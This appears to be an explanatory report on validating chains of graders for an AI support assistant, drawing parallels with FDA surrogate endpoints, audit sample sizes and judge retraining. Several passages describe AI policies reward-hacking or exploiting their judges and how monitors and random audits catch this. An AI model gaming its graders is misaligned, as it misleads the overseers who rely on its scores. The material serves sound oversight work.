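Measuring a policy's success rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 labels if the policy is right 90% of the time. A judge that is right no more often than the policy can't reduce the number of labels needed below 430, however many answers it marks.

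The limit doesn't apply to the shop's old assistant, because the assistant resolves 62% of problems and the small judge agrees with the panel on 90% of its replies. In the shop's first table, ρ² is about 0.62, so the judge could save up to 62% of the panel's marks. The saving will shrink as the assistant improves. If the assistant resolves 95% of problems and the judge still marks 90% of good replies and 90% of bad replies correctly, the judge will make twice as many errors as the assistant, and ρ² will fall to 0.25.

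High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A grader that passed a random 95% of this better assistant's replies would agree with the panel on 90.5% of them and give the right average, but its grades would carry no information about individual replies.

In tests on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving rarely exceeded half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit also allows larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The same limit applies to crowdworkers if they are less accurate than the model they grade.

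Kim and colleagues found that when a judge compares answers with its own, it underrates models more accurate than itself. Without true labels, such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose two new models answer yes-or-no questions, and both get right everything the judge gets right. The better model also gets right more of the questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those answers wrong, so the better model receives the lower score.

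### Choosing an anchor

The labels at the top have to come from somewhere. Four sources are available, and they fail in different ways.

| Anchor | What it can settle | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof or program check | Whether a formally stated claim is true | Most of what users want has no formal statement |
| Delayed outcome | Whether the answer worked in practice | It is slow, and some cases never become clear |
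| Expert panel | Questions that need judgement | Experts can be persuaded, hurried or divided |
| Planted errors | How often a grader catches a known fault | Real faults may be harder to see |

A proof checker is the strongest of these where it applies. It verifies every step, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what people meant, and a person has to read the statement to find out. Ordinary software tests are weaker, because a program can pass every test and fail on an input that nobody tried. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, incorrect programs often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote, even though the policy had never seen them.

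The shop cares most about delayed outcomes, but these can be incomplete. In the melioidosis study, doctors followed patients until death or discharge and still classed 83 of 320 as only possibly infected, including 20 who had died before their course became clear. The shop has the same problem when a customer stops writing and nobody knows why.

An expert panel can also create a standard where none exists. The FDA asks that the panel do this independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a sample. It also rejects any procedure that uses the new test's result to help determine the correct answer, since this favours the new test. A shop would make this mistake if it got a second expert opinion only on replies the small judge had marked as failing.

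The shop can plant errors to estimate what share of errors the panel catches. Suppose it slips 100 replies with wrong refund amounts into the panel's queue, and the panel catches 80. If the panel also finds 12 wrong amounts among the real replies, there were probably about 15. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which Wen and colleagues give a reason to doubt. They tested a method that examines a model's internal activations for signs of bad code. It scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on a model deliberately built to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the errors that their own training had produced.

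The shop can take its planted errors from past replies that fooled the panel and that customers' later messages exposed. A program can check delivery dates and refund amounts, so the shop needs the panel mainly for disputed refunds, where an unhappy customer may shop elsewhere without writing back. For these disputes, the panel has to remain the top grader, and the shop should report the result as the panel's opinion.

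## Decide how far to rely on the chain, and keep checking it

The shop will never have complete evidence, but it still has to decide whether to use the judges' scores to choose its next assistant. Drug regulators often have to act on similarly incomplete evidence about a surrogate. Since 1992, American regulators have been able to approve drugs provisionally in such cases.

### Accelerated approval and its record

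Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces the arrangement to the HIV epidemic, when strict trial standards delayed patients' access to new treatments. It reports 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, half of which became full approvals after a median of 3.2 years.

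The use of surrogate endpoints is best documented for cancer drugs. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* (Chen, Haslam and Prasad, 2020) found 194 approvals between 1992 and mid-2019 that were based on tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival. In 64 of them, the FDA accepted the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. The study found no published correlation between the surrogate and overall survival for 39 of those 64, and a consistently high correlation for only 3.

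Of the 194 approvals, 89 were accelerated. By 2019, 50 of these had become regular approvals, 37 were still provisional and 2 had been withdrawn. Many of the 37 had had little time to convert, since 34 of the 89 approvals dated from 2016 or later. But conversion to regular approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better. Results on survival or on patients' own reports of their health existed for only 31 of the 89, so at least 19 of the 50 converted approvals had neither.

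The other 105 were regular approvals from the start, so the companies did not have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires. Regular approval seems to be the usual route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study in which most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates.

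### How bevacizumab lost its approval

The best-known withdrawal involved bevacizumab (Avastin) for metastatic breast cancer. In the E2100 trial, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel lengthened median progression-free survival from about 6 months to more than 11, but didn't significantly lengthen overall survival. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but the agency granted accelerated approval in February 2008.

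Two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. Bevacizumab delayed progression by only one to three months and again did not extend survival. Its side effects included severe high blood pressure, bleeding and heart failure. In December 2010, the FDA proposed withdrawing the approval. The manufacturer contested the proposal at a public hearing, and the commissioner revoked the approval in November 2011.

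Breast cancer patients had therefore used the drug for nearly four years without evidence that it helped them live longer, including eleven months after the agency had reached its decision. The shop can avoid such a delay by deciding before a release what result would make it restore the old assistant.

### Earlier access against years of uncertainty

Supporters of accelerated approval can point to large benefits. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient on average. Merck says that its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner than it would have under traditional approval.

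Critics object that drugs given accelerated approval are sold before trials confirm that they work. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug initially priced at $56,000 a year, and three FDA advisers resigned over the decision.

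The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Most of the companies, insurers and patient groups that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed accept that some drugs will fail, because earlier approval means weaker evidence. Much of the dispute is about how long the uncertainty lasts and who pays in the meantime.

### The current rules

A law of December 2022 allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also sped up withdrawals of approval and made companies report on their progress about every 180 days. *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), an FDA draft, says the agency will generally require the trial to be under way before approval. A trial counts as under way if it has enrolled its first patients and has a realistic completion date with good prospects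 of meeting it. The agency may waive the requirement for some rare diseases, or for a disease outbreak that hasn't happened yet.

The timing matters because patients have less reason to risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. When the FDA expects this to be a serious problem, it may require the trial to finish enrolling before approval. RAPS reports that the agency would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

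The FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), also a draft, recommends that every randomised cancer trial assess overall survival for signs of harm, even when survival isn't its main measure. In several drug programmes, tumours responded but side effects outweighed the benefit, and patients on the drug died sooner. The draft advises companies to plan the survival analysis in advance, check large trials early enough to stop them if the drug is doing harm, and keep following patients who stop treatment.

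Another draft, from June 2026, says a clinical endpoint is "preferred when feasible" and calls a surrogate an alternative. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests this could signal a broader change in the FDA's thinking on accelerated approval.

The same draft ties the strength of evidence to how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose a trial detects 80% of drugs that work and wrongly passes 2.5% of those that don't. If half of the candidates work, 3% of the positive results are false, but if one in ten works, 22% are. A team whose training changes rarely help should therefore require stronger evidence than the usual threshold for statistical significance before it believes a gain.

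### Three ways to use a chain of graders

The shop can likewise rely on its chain, rely on it provisionally while a study of the target outcome runs, or not rely on it. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how soon the shop could reverse it.

The earlier calculation for drugs, which compared lives saved with lives lost, extends to this case. Suppose a trial on a few customers would delay a full release by w weeks. A good change is worth b a week, and a harmful one costs h a week for the T weeks until the shop notices and reverses it. If p is the probability that the change is harmful, releasing it without waiting pays on average when

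p < bw / (bw + hT)

With a delay of four weeks, the highest acceptable risk is as follows.

| | Shop reverses a bad change after 4 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| A bad change costs as much per week as a good one gains | 50% | 7% |
| It costs ten times as much | 9% | 0.8% |

The shop can therefore act on much weaker evidence if it runs a follow-up study promptly. The study doesn't help with irreversible harm, such as an injury, because all of it may happen before the results are in.

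For the shop, the choices might look like this.

| Decision | If the score misleads | Reliance on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run that isn't improving | The shop wastes some computing | Rely on the small judge |
| Release a new assistant for questions about orders | Customers write in more often until the shop restores the old assistant | Rely provisionally, with results due in a month |
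| Let the assistant advise on faulty gas appliances | Someone may get hurt | Do not rely; experts approve the advice first |

Provisional reliance also requires a confirmatory study that the shop can run. Before releasing the new assistant, the shop should randomly choose a group of customers who will keep the old one. If 8,400 customers keep the old assistant and 84,000 get the new one, the shop can measure the effect on repeat contacts with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

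The FDA's advice on survival applies to this study. Customers whom the assistant hands to human staff should still count in their original group. The shop should also look for serious harm after the first week, and write down the date of the final analysis and the result that would end the release. If the date passes without a result, the shop should go back to trying changes on customers before release.

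### Why the evidence disappears after adoption

Suppose the shop adopts the rule from Schultzberg's example. It releases any change that gains at least 2.94 points, drops any that loses at least 3.02, and tries the rest on customers first. It then measures repeat contacts only for the changes it tries on customers.

Schultzberg points out that the shop wants to control the risk from the changes it releases, but it no longer measures the outcome for these. He proves that the same results in the middle range are compatible with any failure rate among released changes, from 0% to 100%. The shop could extend its fitted line to higher scores, but only by assuming that the line stays straight. Reward hacking could bend the line there, and the shop wouldn't detect it.

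In his simulation, a team considers 150 changes each period and releases about 19 of them based on their scores. From the seventh period on, each point of true gain in the score beyond the first two lowers the outcome by 0.08 points instead of raising it. The failure rate among released changes rises from about 6% to 31%, although the rule was supposed to keep it below 10%.

A statistical monitor that used only the middle range detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the team also measured the outcome for a random 40% of its releases, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs. Detection typically took 3.5 periods, or about 27 audited releases, and the monitor cut harmful releases after the change by about 60%.

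The team has to be willing to stop releasing changes when the monitor gives a warning. In another version, the team kept releasing changes and used the audits only to refit its line. This prevented fewer harmful releases, and the failure rate among releases rose to 36%.

The team must audit a random sample of releases, because it learns little about the rest if it audits only those it doubts or can easily measure. The audits needn't delay a release, since the shop can give the change to most customers and keep a small random group on the old version.

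### How many audits are enough

If the shop audits 59 random cases from those it accepts on their scores and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among accepted cases is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding no failures in 59 audits would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 audits, the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Audits needed with no failures | With one failure |
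|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Before it starts, the shop has to choose how many audits to run and how many failures to allow. If it kept auditing until it found 59 successes in a row, it would eventually find them at almost any failure rate.

This audit is cheap for single replies. For $590, the panel could mark 59 random replies that the small judge passed. In the shop's first table, the judge passed 124 of the old assistant's replies, and 10 of them (8%) were wrong. At that rate, the chance of finding no failures in 59 replies is less than 1%, so the audit would almost certainly stop the shop from claiming a 5% limit.

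Fifty-nine clean audits can easily miss rare disasters such as dangerous advice, so the shop still has to search for those separately. The limit also applies only to cases like those audited. If the shop audited replies about order tracking from this month's assistant, the limit doesn't apply to replies about disputed refunds or to next month's assistant.

Auditing whole changes is harder. A team that releases one change a month would need almost five years to audit 59, and each audit gives only a noisy estimate of whether the change helped. The team would do better to compare the average effect with the prediction, because this comparison uses the size of each effect as well as its direction. In Schultzberg's example, released changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average. With the noise levels he assumes, about eight audits would give the team an 80% chance of noticing if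 the average had dropped to zero.

This comparison should use the changes the team actually makes. Schultzberg warns that teams may revise a change until its score just clears the threshold and then stop. Their releases would then cluster at the threshold, where the risk of failure is 10%, and the average risk would be above the 5% that the model predicts.

### Updating the judge with expert feedback

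When audits show that a policy has learned to exploit the judge, developers can repair the judge and continue training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests ways to do this repeatedly during training. In the simplest version, Ye and Benton train a policy against a judge, which they call a proxy, and have an expert score 100 outputs every 50 steps. When the expert's scores fall significantly, they stop training, collect the expert's written comments on fresh outputs, update the judge and resume.

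They tried this with Qwen3-8B writing short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for experiments in AI safety research. Each judge started as a copy of its policy model. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, replaced the human experts so that an expert model could score everything in a comparison run. The table gives each method's gain as a share of the gain from training directly on the expert model's scores.

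| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped when the expert's scores fell | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with a rubric rewritten after feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge retrained on the expert's written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

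Rewriting the rubric took few resources, but it helped only with stories, and mostly the first time. Retraining the judge worked much better. Ye and Benton did this at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

The expert's comments mattered as well as the scores. A judge retrained on the scores alone failed within 200 steps after every update. Choosing outputs on which the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert produced no better rewritten prompts than choosing at random. Ye and Benton also found the damage hard to reverse once a policy had over-optimised, which is another reason for the shop to save copies throughout a run.

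The smallest retraining budget for stories was 3,000 expert samples at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. The shop's run of 1,200 steps would use 6,000 samples, which would cost $60,000 at the panel's price per mark, compared with $12 million for having the panel mark everything. Written comments would cost more than marks. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a model's judgments are probably more consistent than a human panel's, so the savings with people could well be smaller.

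The shop should also hold back some panel marks when it retrains the judge, so it can use them to test independently whether the new judge is better.

### When to validate again

An updated judge should be treated as a new judge, even if it is more accurate. Suppose its sensitivity + specificity − 1 rises from 0.85 to 0.95 on both arms. Every measured gain then grows by 12%, so a change that used to score 2.7 points now scores 3.0 and exceeds the old threshold of 2.94. The shop would release a change that it used to try on customers first, even though the change itself is the same.

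Each of the following should lead the shop to check the affected link again before relying on it.

| What changed | What may no longer hold | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New generation of the policy | The judge's error rates, since the new model writes differently and makes different mistakes | The calibration test on a random sample of its replies |
| New judge version, prompt or rubric | The threshold and the size of measured gains | Rescore stored replies from past runs and refit the line |
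| New type of task | The judge's accuracy, which can differ greatly between subjects | Panel marks for the new tasks, then a trial on customers |
| New training method, or a longer run | The relation between score and outcome, since the policy may find new flaws | Panel marks on copies saved throughout a run |
| New treatment of customers after the reply | The link from the panel's marks to repeat contacts | A new comparison with repeat contacts |

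The last row is easy to overlook because neither the assistant nor the judges have changed. Progression-free survival became a weaker surrogate in colorectal cancer once patients had more drugs to try after their disease progressed. The shop could have the same problem if it started phoning every customer who had received a poor reply.

Rescoring stored replies is the cheapest of these checks because the shop has already paid for the panel's marks. It can run the new judge on both arms of every past run in an afternoon. But the shop also needs fresh panel marks from the first run that trains against the new judge, as it would with any repaired judge.
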